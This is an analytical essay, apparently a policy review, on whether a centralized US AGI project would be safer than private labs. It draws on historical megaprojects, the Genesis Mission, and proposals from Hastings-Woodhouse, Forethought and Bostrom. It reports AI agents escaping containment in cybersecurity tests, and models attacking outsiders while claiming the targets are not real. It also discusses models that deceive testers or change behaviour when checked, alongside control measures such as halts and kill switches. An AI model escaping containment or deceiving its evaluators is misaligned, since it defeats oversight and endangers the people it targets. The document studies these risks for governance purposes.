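Each two or three weeks of Anthropic's pause therefore adds about one day of delay. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait causing a 37-day delay and a 60-day wait causing a 126-day delay. It uses the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The paper also notes that Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, far more than these measures would provide.

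The six-week pause could have a large benefit even without delaying any capabilities, if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic will do this.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But both want the government to be able to block the training or use of a dangerous model. This would make a pause enforceable, unlike the voluntary ones, and would not require a merger.

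### What competition explains

Some of these failures would plausibly be rarer without domestic competition. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers. Companies keep their pauses short partly because rivals are close behind, and a promise to stop unilaterally is harder to keep when stopping means losing customers. Competition may also have rushed the work that led to the accidents, but none of the published accounts establishes this.

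Other failures could happen to any developer. A contractor can connect a test to the internet by mistake, a supplier's software can let intruders in, an employee can be disloyal, and a filter can have an unnoticed gap. The hardest problem is models that attack outsiders while stating that the targets are not real. It comes from the methods all developers use, so merging the companies would not remove it, although one project with a long lead would have more time to study it.

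Competition may also prevent some failures. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this and offers no figures, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing training for safety reasons within a few months of each other. They may have influenced each other or just had similar accidents.

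The companies' record provides the least evidence about abuse of power. None of these incidents involved an executive using AI to escape the control of a board or a government. But executives decided largely by themselves when to pause, which promises to drop and what evaluators could publish. In a central project, officials would make those decisions.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission, the US government's own AI programme, in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The programme's main aim is to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. Its goals do not include building AGI, and it has not merged any companies.

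About 15 federal agencies have joined the Genesis Mission and committed more than $5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The Department of Energy has unveiled a shared computing platform and is cleaning up old scientific datasets so that AI can use them. In the summer of 2026, it announced 278 initial awards to research teams from a $293 million funding round. Companies were on more of those teams than any other kind of organization, including universities and national laboratories.

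The programme depends heavily on the companies that a central project would absorb. Eleven of them have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Most of this is probably worth less than its stated value, since companies value credits for their own products at the price they would charge.

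The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, said the programme was "limited by funding" and could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

Reports have also accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed this in an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Officials have a motive to draw on other budgets when Congress gives a programme less than its plans require, but that does not prove they did so here. The dispute is at least public, whereas the Manhattan Project avoided one by keeping its budget from most of Congress.

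Genesis is too different from an AGI project for us to use it to predict how safe one would be, and one year is too short to judge a programme meant to last ten years. It shows that the government now rents frontier AI instead of building it. To run a central project, the government would have to take over the companies' staff, models and data centres, or spend far more than Congress has been willing to give Genesis. In either case, it would initially rely on the companies' staff to tell it what was safe.

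### Influence without ownership

A government can also change what companies do without owning them. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If this one commentator's account is right, it is the strongest example so far of a state stopping private AI companies, though it affected sales, not training. Governments can also use persuasion, which is milder. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's, which include admitting outside evaluators.

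The most sensitive case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government before anyone else. According to a summary by the news site Digg, The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

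In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The statement did not announce a pause, and it is not clear whether the companies had refused the NSA's request, accepted part of it or were still discussing it.

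This arrangement had some of the benefits that supporters expect from a central project. The government learned of a dangerous discovery early, and the companies, though separate and private, kept the details from spreading. But the NSA had to ask two companies and could not be sure that either would agree. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies had just made similar discoveries separately, which supports her point.

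The request also shows why outsiders might want companies to be able to refuse. The NSA protects American networks, but it also collects foreign intelligence, and unpublished weaknesses can help it do that. The companies warned the public that a problem existed and said they would move their own switch to newer encryption up to the first half of 2027. If the government had owned the only laboratory, officials could have ordered the same pause in secret and decided alone whether to issue a warning.

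## How an AGI project differs from past megaprojects

To own the only frontier laboratory in the country, the US government would have to take over companies that already have working models. Most of the projects in the record did not begin with such a takeover. No American company was making atomic bombs in 1942. In AI, by contrast, the main players, intellectual property and investment are private, as *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) points out. A South China Morning Post commentary describes the state as the owner of the Manhattan Project but only a tenant in the Genesis Mission. Government takeovers of working industries may therefore be a better guide than construction projects.

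### Taking over working companies

The US government controlled the country's telephone system for one year, from 31 July 1918. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), President Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power to take control only if telegraph workers went on strike, and Congress then gave him that power for the duration of the First World War. He used it six days after signing the law.

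The Post Office took charge, though it had never run a telephone network. Postmaster General Albert Burleson told all the companies' employees to keep working under the same managers, and in December he gave day-to-day control to a board of industry executives. The government guaranteed the dividend of AT&T, the largest company, and took on the risks.

The government's control of the telephone companies was loose, but it changed the industry. Burleson wanted one national system and approved 34 mergers of competing companies. Janson and Yoo argue that this policy helped AT&T regain its monopoly, which lasted long after government control ended. A merger of AI companies could likewise outlast the emergency that justified it.

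Burleson also raised prices, and courts in ten states tried to stop him. The Supreme Court sided with Burleson, but anger over the increases helped persuade politicians to return the system to its owners. The main complaint at the hearings on its return was that the government could not control costs. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* says service was poor too. Opponents of public ownership blamed mismanagement, while supporters blamed soaring demand and wartime limits on expansion.

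The railways did better than the telephones. The government ran them from December 1917 until March 1920, with more than two million workers. Hanna, who favours public ownership, credits the government with joining up the network, making overdue repairs and ordering thousands of new cars and engines. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* also describes the system as efficient. Experienced railway managers filled the supervisory posts (Financial History, 2024), so relying on industry insiders cannot explain why the telephones did worse. Labour relations may have mattered more, because the government raised railway workers' wages while Burleson held telephone workers' wages down and provoked a strike.

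Janson and Yoo conclude that public operation works best when the technology is stable, the risks are well defined, the service needs little new investment and its supporters have realistic expectations. Frontier AI fails at least the first three conditions.

During the Second World War, the US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, according to the legal site Lawfare. Many of these seizures were too short to show how well the state could run a business. In the winter of 1943–44, for example, it held the railways for 19 days and made their presidents colonels. It kept 17 American subsidiaries of German and Japanese companies for a median of seven years, and replaced most of the directors at many of them. Hanna reports that these subsidiaries generally did well financially. But they sold established products such as dyes, beer and eyeglasses, and did not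 need to invent a new technology.

An AI company might also resist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes how Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered its model off military systems. When soldiers carried the chief executive of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his headquarters in 1944, the shops could still sell goods without him. A government could seize a data centre just as easily, but the researchers it needed to continue the work could resign.

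A central project that started with working companies would have staff, computers and a product on its first day, so the construction record overstates the risk that it would fail to deliver. That record also understates the difficulty of oversight, because the new agency would depend on the companies' executives from the start, as Burleson did. The takeovers, in turn, may understate the risk of abuse of power. Burleson hoped to keep the telephones, but they were expensive and unpopular, so giving them back was easy. Officials would have far more reason to keep a technology that gave them decisive power.

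### Scale

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates what the United States could achieve if it pooled its AI chips and spent as heavily as it did on its most famous projects. Private companies have since exceeded that level of spending.

| Effort | Share of US GDP | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion in the 2025 economy |
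| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion in the 2025 economy |
| AI investment in the US, 2026 | 1.8% | $581 billion |
| AI investment in the US, 2027 (forecast) | 2.5% | – |

The last two rows come from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* also finds that the AI boom takes a much larger share of the economy than the Manhattan or Apollo projects did.

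Berg and Ho measured the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. A dollar's worth of chips performed about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they expected that figure to rise by 30% a year, so three years of purchases would be worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99, times the first. The chips would run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of capacity, in a number format that doubles their speed. Multiplying these together gives

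0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A second method, based on the AI chips Nvidia was likely to sell in the United States, gave about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the trend. The computers would need 7.4 gigawatts, which Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply.

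A government that matched Apollo's funding today would spend less than half of what companies are already investing in AI in the United States. Most of the acceleration would therefore have to come from pooling the companies' computers. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times more computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. That estimate may be too high if the project had to keep serving the companies' customers. The Manhattan Project is too optimistic a precedent for how much public money could speed up AI, because in 1942 there was hardly any private spending to overtake.

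The size of an AGI project also makes it harder to stop. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that have not yet begun. A government that took over such a company could have to pay for equipment that sat idle during a pause. It would also need Congress to keep funding the project, and Congress has refused to fund even the far smaller Genesis Mission in full.

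### Data centres and training runs

Much AI spending goes on large numbers of similar machines. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, though even 16 months would have been very impressive for a similar project. Repeatable designs have kept overruns low on solar farms, so comparing this part of the work to nuclear power plants is probably too pessimistic. But data centres can still be late. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delayed deliveries of computing capacity.

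Training a new model is less predictable. Engineers first try their methods in smaller runs, and each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones, so extra money cannot shorten the sequence by much. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed far more human effort than expected. The IT projects, with their fat tail of extreme overruns, are a better comparison here.

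This difference could hide serious problems in the research. Suppose, with invented shares, that $180 billion of a $200 billion budget paid for data centres that overran by 1%, like solar farms, and $20 billion paid for research that overran by 73%, like the average IT project. The whole project would be only 8% over budget, too little to trigger the reviews that US law requires for weapons programmes. Legislators would see a project close to its budget while the research that determined whether the system was safe was badly behind.

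### No agreed finish line

In July 1945 a test explosion in New Mexico proved that the plutonium bomb worked, but no single test could settle whether an AI system is AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) defines AGI more strictly than most, so a project could reach AGI by another definition and still be years from meeting the USCC's. Physicists also understood the principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence from which to calculate what AGI requires.

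The record of past megaprojects is in one way too pessimistic a guide to an AGI project. An unfinished bomb is useless, but an AI that falls short of AGI can still be useful, so a sponsor could stop early without wasting everything spent so far.

The record of past megaprojects understates the risk that nobody would choose to stop an AGI project. The atomic bomb project began with a clear purpose, yet work continued after Germany surrendered. An AGI project without an agreed test of success would never reach a point where somebody had to consider whether to continue. If stricter safety rules applied only to AGI, managers could also avoid them by arguing that their system did not qualify.

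### Pace

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so developers can change their systems faster than governments usually investigate or set budgets. Congress normally sets budgets once a year. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend at least $640 billion on capital investment that year. By July, according to Fitzgerald, the figure was at least $720 billion.

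Inquiries take longer still. NASA published its investigation of Starliner 20 months after the capsule's launch. In Gan's scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. If an accident happened at the start of that race, an inquiry as slow as NASA's would finish too late, after the laboratories had built such AI.

Some reforms came quickly, as the Navy's did after it lost the submarine Thresher, and AI can speed up investigations, as it did when Anthropic searched its transcripts. But most reforms in the record came years after a disaster, and the reformers could assume that the technology would be much the same when they finished. An AGI project is therefore less likely to learn from accidents in time than the record suggests.

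### Weights that spread and systems that act

Stolen weights are ready to run, whereas a stolen bomb design still had to be turned into a bomb, so a forecast based on the nuclear record would overestimate how much time a country would have after a theft. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses a related lesson that the researcher Toby Ord drew from the Manhattan Project. Ord expected important ideas to leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind and little time to work on safety at the end. If he is right, the lead that Aschenbrenner plans to use partly for safety work may not last.

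The other difference is that the product can cause an accident by its own actions. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Hazardous materials from past projects, such as plutonium, could not try to escape. The Navy's reactor limits and NASA's inspections were designed for machines that don't change their behavior when people check them, so controlling AI is likely to be harder than their success suggests.

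AI accidents are easier to study in one respect, because investigators can rerun them. AISI could replay Mythos 5's attack with different evidence, whereas the Challenger investigators couldn't relaunch the shuttle on a warmer day to see whether the seals held. Investigators may therefore be able to find out more about an AI accident than we would expect from past inquiries, provided that the developer keeps the transcripts and shares them.

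### The argument over nuclear comparisons

Many of these differences come up in a broader dispute about whether nuclear history should guide AI policy. Gibbons notes that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, and wants the government to have time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

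Others object to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for policy to rest on the analogy. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous.

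Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history sets out the usual criticisms of the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies do most of the work on AI, and progress is fast and hard to predict. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima left no doubt about what a nuclear bomb could do.

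Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. Nuclear strategy gives people precise terms for describing rivalry between states. Failed policies can serve as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A rival might see a Western AGI project's offer to share control the same way. Equally ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to consider because governments seriously discussed such a plan.

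This defence is persuasive, but if a policy's failure to transfer also counts as a useful lesson, almost any comparison will look worthwhile. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the review was likely to find people who considered that history useful. Several of them acknowledged that history cannot be rerun to test what would have happened otherwise.

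The comparison is more reliable for questions about organization than about technology. Gibbons notes, for example, that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, a concern about concentrated power that does not depend on how a bomb works. Safety staff at the weapons plants deferred to production managers for reasons unrelated to the physics of uranium, and NASA's safety staff, who dealt with rockets, were in much the same position. A failure that recurs in organizations with such different technologies is more likely to recur in an AI laboratory than one that depended on a particular machine.

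The table applies this test to the main findings from earlier projects.

| Finding from past projects | Transfers | Correction for an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers who depend on a programme for money or expertise tend to give way to it | Well | Too hopeful, since most experts would already work for the project |
| Managers with a deadline make engineers prove that something is dangerous | Well | Too hopeful, since an AI's faults may be harder to prove |
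| Secrecy hides hazards from workers and neighbours | Well | Little correction needed |
| Large projects continue after their original purpose has gone | Well | Too hopeful, since AGI has no agreed finish line |
| Large projects run late and over budget | Partly | Too gloomy for data centres, about right for research and software |
| Governments that take over an industry rely on its managers | Partly | Too hopeful, since telephones and railways changed far more slowly |
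| Strict rules and independent checks prevented accidents on submarines | Partly | Too hopeful, since nobody has tested limits for AGI |
| Spies obtain designs, but building the product still takes years | Poorly | Too hopeful, since stolen weights are ready to run |
| Inquiries lead to reform before the technology has changed much | Poorly | Too hopeful, since AI may change within months |
| Public money greatly speeds up a new technology | Poorly | Too hopeful, since private spending is already larger |
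| Governments return industries they have seized | Poorly | Too hopeful, since AGI could give its owner decisive power |

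## Safeguards proposed for a central project

Several of the failures most likely to recur in an AGI project came from how people organized earlier projects, so a government could try to design the project to prevent them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might do this, without taking a position on whether it should centralize AGI.

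The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse does not name the experts, say how many there were or list the questions, so readers cannot tell how far the experts agreed. The proposals are therefore one researcher's informed argument rather than survey findings.

The paper announces four priorities but gives only three. The project should keep measuring how hard it is to align powerful AI, for example by checking whether fixes for deception still work as models grow. Its leaders should stay willing to abandon the race if they cannot win it safely. They should also plan from the start for the world after AGI, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this last aim may be impossible, in which case diplomacy should come first. Seven safety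 features follow from these priorities.

### Warnings and dissent

The first feature is a set of rules for reporting bad news. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors about once a quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and each time effective computing power (which takes better algorithms into account) grew by a set factor. In 2025 that factor was two in OpenAI's rules, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. If effective computing power grew a hundredfold, a factor of two would trigger six reports, while a factor of six would trigger two.

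For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials at once. In its first year, it cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But before the Challenger launch, managers never passed the engineers' warning to their superiors, so staff would also need a duty to send alerts.

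Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel required to resolve the dispute. The closest precedent is at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, review the case and the dissenter can appeal. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, so a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous.

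The law offers weaker protection. It covers contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger would be hard to prove for an AI that had not yet done anything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

The reported threat to deport Joseph Rotblat shows why dissenters need protection, but there is less evidence that formal channels for dissent work. Thiokol's engineers argued openly against launching Challenger and were overruled, so a dissent panel would do little good unless it could pause the work while it deliberated.

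### Stopping the work

Under the second feature, any member of the technical staff could order a halt to a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who ordered the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board. The president could also order a halt.

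Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because others can inspect a faulty car part, while someone who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers may have little evidence to show an hour later. A saboteur could also abuse the power to stop work, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that risk because a false alarm would not last long.

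The project would pause for longer at checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before staff used the model in their own work, and before it gained access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

The record supports this rule more strongly than anything else in the plan. Before both shuttle accidents, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and they couldn't. This rule would instead require proof of safety. The NRC applies a similar rule to reactors, whose designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an advanced AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a project that followed the rule would probably have to pause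 until the science improved. A government racing a rival would be tempted to lower the standard instead.

### A board that can refuse

The third feature is the board, which Congress would give the legal power to forbid the project from training a larger model or using a new one internally. Its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks, and its authority would cover technical safety but not strategy.

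Hastings-Woodhouse takes the appointment rules partly from the board that oversees the nuclear weapons plants. That board can only advise, but Hastings-Woodhouse adds the power to refuse. Evidence from other projects supports adding this power. The French nuclear regulator halted part of ITER's assembly, and the Navy's separate technical authorities can refuse exceptions to submarine safety rules.

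An AGI project that needed a board's vote to pass each checkpoint would have to stop if the board lost its quorum. The weapons plants, by contrast, kept operating after their safety board lost its quorum in 2025. The voting requirement would give a president a strong reason to fill empty seats, though perhaps with people who could be relied on to vote yes.

### Auditors, outsiders and Congress

The fourth feature is two internal teams that would monitor the project. Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. At each checkpoint, risk monitors would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they would have no say in whether to proceed. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them. It did not recommend separate staff for the two tasks, because it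 feared they would communicate poorly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separating the staff.

NASA's experience supports keeping safety work separate from the schedule. However, the Shuttle programmes paid the people who checked them. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan does not fix this problem, since it proposes no separate budget for either team.

The auditors could work under a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand documents and investigate whistleblowers' complaints. The defence secretary must send their findings to Congress twice a year, and they become public within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security. Such audits have a mixed record, since GAO identified the main faults at the weapons plants in 1981 but could not get them corrected.

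Outside experts would need security clearances, and the paper suggests recruiting them from independent groups such as METR. A legal right to information would not be enough, since the safety board for the weapons plants has one and still reported eight denials of access in 2026. A stronger rule would prevent the project from passing a checkpoint until the experts confirmed that they had seen everything they asked for.

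None of the seven features covers how Congress would control a secret budget. Congress would create the board and read the audits, but the plan does not specify which legislators would see the spending or the safety findings. During the Manhattan Project, even Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt died. An AGI project costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to hide, but officials could still conceal what the money was for.

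### Rivals and automated research

The fifth feature is an office that would track China's progress and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The office would prepare for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of model weights and a coup by people inside the project.

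One proposed safeguard is an office, separate from the project's builders, that would assess rivals' progress. The imagined races against Germany and the Soviet Union support that aim. But the CIA built no missiles and still overestimated the Soviet arsenal, so separating the analysts from the builders would not guarantee accuracy. The office would also have to share its corrections more widely than officials shared the corrected missile estimate of 1961.

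The sixth feature is research into verification, so that rivals who agreed to slow down could check on each other. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for enforcing a limit on nuclear tests, which shows that enemies can cooperate on such work. AI is harder to inspect than uranium, because inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but a data centre keeps no physical trace of which computations it ran. One answer is to build controls into the chips, which could, for example, stop working without a valid licence. RAND thought this was possible but would probably take several years. Supporters of a more flexible design expected convincing prototypes after about 18 months of concerted work.

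The last feature would limit how much of the research AI systems could do. The board would decide how much authority to give the systems and how far they could speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, people would need at least 30 times as many hours to review each month's work, so a team of 100 reviewers would have to grow to at least 3,000. The historical record contains almost no evidence on whether such a limit would hold, apart from the Navy's limits for its reactors.

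### Limits on one person's control

Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside the paper's scope, except for how to prepare for a possible coup. The board could stop a president from training a dangerous model, but the plan has little to stop the president from misusing a safe one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States found a joint project with eight allies and hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Choosing the AI's goals, releasing its weights or deploying it would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

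Physical controls would back up these rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible. One difficulty is that a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so whoever controlled the computers while it was running might be able to copy it.

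The voting rules come from Intelsat, an international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

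Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. It gave contracts to members' companies only if their price and quality were competitive, whereas ITER divides the work among its members by treaty. The comparison suggests that a multinational project can be quick if one member leads and the others do not each have to build a part. But the United States already had most of the technology Intelsat needed, and armed forces sent secret messages over their own satellites. Members of a joint AGI project would have to share the technology that mattered most to their security.

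### Keeping AGI in companies

A government could also try to limit how much control anyone has over AGI by leaving its development to private companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop development, but would promise not to seize them. The companies would also strengthen their own governance, for example with boards that met more often and had staff to investigate problems. Bostrom does not choose between one company and several.

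The main advantage of an AGI company open to foreign investors over a Manhattan Project is what Bostrom calls a dual veto. Both the company and the government would have to consent to a dangerous system, whereas a government project needs only the government's consent. Foreign investors would also share the profits, which might make their countries less eager to race or sabotage the work.

Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they alone shared a national project equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership.

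That comparison is better evidence about money than about control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000. If 5% of the shares were the 1,000-vote kind, their owners would cast 98% of the votes.

Bostrom argues against a CERN for AGI because a treaty would take too long, governments would have to find enormous sums, and staff from many countries would make secrets hard to keep. An Intelsat for AGI would share the first two problems and would also exclude private investors, whose influence could help protect the project from seizure by its host. Bostrom admits that other countries might see either model as more legitimate than an American company, and that a rival such as China might be more willing to give up its own project for one.

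The investment model has its own weak points, some of which come from the measures meant to reassure investors. A company could store its weights in several countries to make them harder to seize, but that would give spies more places to attack. It could also lobby against nationalization, and the same lobbyists could work against regulation. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow for AGI, so officials might have to work inside the company, which would make investors more worried about a takeover.

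Other objections appear in *open global investment comparisons and critique*. Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, complained that the open global investment model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger to everyone. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to punish people retroactively for following existing rules, but that governments could tax very large gains more heavily.

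Forethought objects that corporate governance was not designed or tested to control political power. But Forethought also supports part of Bostrom's case, because a government can monitor a company and take control of it if it becomes too powerful, while nothing comparable restrains a government's own project.

The dual veto would also be weak if the company relied on the government for contracts, power or permits, as Thiokol relied on NASA's business before the Challenger launch.

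### Which safeguards need a merger

Governments could apply nearly all of the seven features without merging the companies.

| Feature | Evidence from past projects | With several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Strong on the need, weak on whether formal channels work | A law could require them in every company |
| Halts and safety cases | Strongly favours making builders prove safety | A regulator would have to hold all companies to one standard |
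| Board with power to refuse | Favourable, if the board stays independent | Easier to staff, since more experts would work outside any one developer |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors find faults but often cannot get them fixed | Possible, though companies would guard trade secrets |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Favours the aim | A government task in either case |
| Verification research | Encouraging for nuclear tests, absent for AI | A government task in either case |
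| Limits on automated research | Almost none | A regulator would have to set one limit for all |

According to Hastings-Woodhouse, one clear advantage of a merger is that a single project could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing, without fear that a less careful company would gain by ignoring them. A regulator with the power to enforce the thresholds could achieve the same among domestic companies, as in Gan's common rule, but neither arrangement would bind a foreign rival.

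*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also treats merging companies as only one option. In its mathematical model, regulating companies' resources, giving them ways to commit themselves, or adding a cautious public developer can also improve the outcome in some conditions.

The comparison table in *open global investment comparisons and critique* rates government-run projects somewhat higher than Bostrom's model on enforcing safety standards. That rating is a judgement, and the government's poor enforcement of standards at its own weapons plants is evidence against it. A merger would still let a single order stop all the work and let safety teams share results that competitors now hide from each other.

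### What would keep the rules in force

A project that succeeded could become powerful enough to ignore its own safeguards. Safeguards set by executive order are easy to cancel even before then. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An act of Congress, such as the one that would create the board, is harder to undo but depends on Congress continuing to support it.

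Treaties are less secure than they look. Under American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. Informal agreements are even weaker. In an appendix added in August 2025, Bostrom notes that Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1944 that full atomic cooperation would continue after the war until both countries agreed to end it. Congress ended most of that cooperation in 1946.

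Bostrom considers property rights a firmer foundation, because the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue. But compensation would protect the investors' money without keeping the company independent. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

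Physical controls do not depend on a court. Bostrom suggests that several countries could hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four, any six countries could stop the data centres by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone. The host government would still have the buildings and the soldiers, so it might be able to remove the controls, but that would take time and the other countries might notice.

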